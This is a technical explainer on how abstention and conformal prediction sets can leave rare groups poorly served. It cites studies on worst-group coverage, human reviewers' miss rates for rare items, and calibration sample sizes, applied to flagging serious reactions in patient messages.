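Letting a system abstain when it is unsure usually makes its remaining answers more accurate on average, but accuracy on the worst group may rise only a little or even fall. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. When the model answered only the half of the MultiNLI questions on which it was most confident, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group, but from 77% to 95% on the next-worst. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

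Abstention can lower accuracy on a rare group because the model may be confident when it is wrong. Suppose it gets six of ten rare items right and is confident about three of those six and all four of its errors. If it abstains on the three unsure items, its accuracy on the items it still answers is 43%, down from 60%, and none of the errors reaches a person. Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy in every group for models trained with group DRO, which already had similar accuracy across groups. Abstention therefore does not fully replace better training.

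*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites several studies in which uncertainty was concentrated in under-represented groups, and warns that abstention can then widen the gaps between groups. In extraction, heavy abstention on a rare category may be acceptable if reviewers handle those cases well. Shrestha and Kim's system sent every uncertain X-ray finding to a person, which is expensive but safer than accepting findings that were mostly wrong.

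Results pooled across categories can look good even if one category gains nothing. In *VERDI* (2026), a paper on language models that judge answers, sending 17% to 23% of the judgements to a person caught 71% to 88% of the errors. The model seemed confident about the errors that remained, and a rare category could account for many of them.

Reading some of the unflagged items is a useful safeguard. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for food-assistance payments in the United States. When the AI detected 60% of detectable errors instead of 100%, the number of jurisdictions meeting their target fell from 21 to 17 if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also carried out ordinary reviews.

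### How well people catch rare items

People miss a larger share of items when the items are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells in images. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of those images. Taking the majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because a majority improves on its members only if each is right more often than wrong.

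If reviewers missed half of the serious reactions in the patient messages flagged for them, overall recall would be below 48%, even with a system that flags 95% of such reactions. Flagging should make the reviewers' task easier, because at 1% prevalence and a 5% false-alarm rate, about one in six flagged messages reports a reaction, compared with about one in 1,900 unflagged messages. Lapses in attention are therefore likely to be a bigger problem when reviewers read unflagged messages.

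Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app, where 20% of the images showed cancerous cells. With yes-or-no answers, groups of nine missed 28% of these cells. The researchers then asked other users for probabilities and corrected those estimates using images with known answers. Groups using this method missed about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Making half of the practice images positive also reduced misses but increased false alarms. A hospital could try the same idea by mixing messages with known serious reactions into the review queue, although the experiment doesn't show that this works for text.

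Studies of clinical text differ widely on how well human reviewers catch errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, with similar results for omissions and other mistakes. *For the record*, a review of dictation and note-writing software, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The tasks are too different to support a general figure. A hospital needs to measure its own reviewers' recall, for example with planted cases, before relying on them as a safeguard.

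### Prediction sets

A prediction set lists every label that remains plausible, instead of forcing the system to choose one. Conformal prediction is a way to build such sets so that they contain the true label at a stated rate, called the coverage. For 90% coverage, the basic method works as follows:

1. Hold back labelled examples that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration examples.
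2. Give each one a score for how badly its true label fits, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that label.
3. Find the threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed, with a small correction for sample size.
4. For a new item, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.80, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 20%. A passage about yellow eyes might get 70% for "symptom", 25% for "serious reaction" and 5% for "dose change". The set would contain the first two labels, so a reviewer would see that a serious reaction is still possible.

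The prediction sets should contain labels from a fixed list, because sets of free text can become too large to be useful. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025), sets of possible next tokens reached 91.2% coverage but contained 847 tokens on average.

The 90% guarantee applies to all items together, so coverage for a rare group can be far below 90%. Octadion and colleagues studied this on Waterbirds and CelebA, using four pretrained image networks and five training methods, including ordinary training and a form of group DRO. With CLIP, ordinary training and one threshold for all groups, the sets contained the right answer for 89% of all Waterbirds images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land.

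The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let $\pi$ now be the worst group's share of the calibration data, $F_w$ its coverage under the shared threshold, and $F_r$ the coverage of the remaining groups. If overall coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$, then $\pi F_w+(1-\pi)F_r=1-\alpha$. Subtracting $F_w$ from both sides gives the worst group's shortfall:

$$(1-\alpha)-F_w=(1-\pi)(F_r-F_w)$$

Waterbirds on land made up 2.5% of the calibration data. With 51% coverage for this group, the other groups need to average only 91% for overall coverage to reach 90%. The rare group then falls short of the overall rate by 0.975 × (0.91 − 0.51) = 0.39, or 39 percentage points. This shortfall disappears if the groups' score distributions match or if each group gets its own threshold. Robust training may bring the distributions closer together.

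The table compares the two kinds of threshold. The middle columns give worst-group coverage for an ordinary model, and the last two show how much worst-group coverage varied across training methods, in points.

| Images and network | Shared threshold | Per-group thresholds | Range, shared | Range, per-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 87.0% | 29.0 | 0.8 |
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% | 35.8 | 2.4 |
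| Waterbirds, DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 86.5% | 21.7 | 0.7 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 88.0% | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 82.2% | 88.6% | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| CelebA, DINOv2 | 81.3% | 88.5% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 80.4% | 88.6% | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The ranges leave out training runs with very low worst-group accuracy, including ordinary training in the last two rows. Adding the excluded methods back raised the largest per-group range only from 2.4 to 2.7 points.

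Averaged over training methods, worst-group coverage with per-group thresholds was 85.6% to 88.4%, below the 90% target. Most of this gap comes from reporting the lowest of four noisy group estimates. Mean coverage over groups was 90.2%, and in simulations where every group had a valid threshold, the lowest group coverage still averaged 87.0% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA.

Per-group thresholds achieve this coverage partly by returning larger sets. For waterbirds on land under CLIP, the average set grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. Since there are only two labels, at least 28% of these photographs must have received both, which doesn't tell the user which kind of bird is shown. The thresholds also leave the model's best guess unchanged, so they cannot improve its accuracy as retraining can. When Octadion and colleagues retrained the whole ResNet-50 network with group DRO, worst-group accuracy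 on Waterbirds rose from 51.6% to 73.8%.

The method transfers to extraction in principle. The system can test each candidate label against that label's own threshold without knowing the item's true category. But an extractor first has to find the passage. If it finds 90% of serious reactions and the sets cover 90% of those, only 81% of serious reactions are covered overall. Octadion and colleagues' results come from two image tasks with two labels each, so they don't show how large the sets would become under a scheme with 38 sub-labels.

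### How many examples a threshold needs

For a group with $n$ calibration examples, the threshold is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th lowest score. If that position is greater than $n$, no finite threshold gives the guarantee. A group therefore needs at least nine calibration examples for 90% coverage, because eight would require the ninth-lowest score, and at least 99 for 99% coverage.

These minimums guarantee coverage only on average over possible calibration samples. With nine examples, the threshold is the highest of their scores, and there is a 13% chance ($0.8^9$) that true coverage is below 80%. To be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%, the developer needs 29 examples, and for at least 99% coverage, 299. These are the same numbers required for a recall test with no misses. The rarest label in the patient messages has fewer than 29 examples.

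*Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) notes that under the strict method, a category with too few calibration examples gets an infinite threshold, so every prediction set includes it. This never misses the category but sends every item to review. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) instead clusters categories with similar scores and gives each cluster one threshold. That requires some examples of the rare category, and it can hide a failure if that category is harder than the others in its cluster.

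Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, tried to predict thresholds for categories with no calibration examples from features of the model's final layer, such as how close a category lies to its neighbours. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this raised worst-category coverage by 5.8 points without increasing the average set size. The method needs the model's internal weights and enough other categories to learn from, so it would not work for a language model available only through an online service. With fewer than about 35 test examples per category, even thresholds chosen using the test answers showed no measurable gain.
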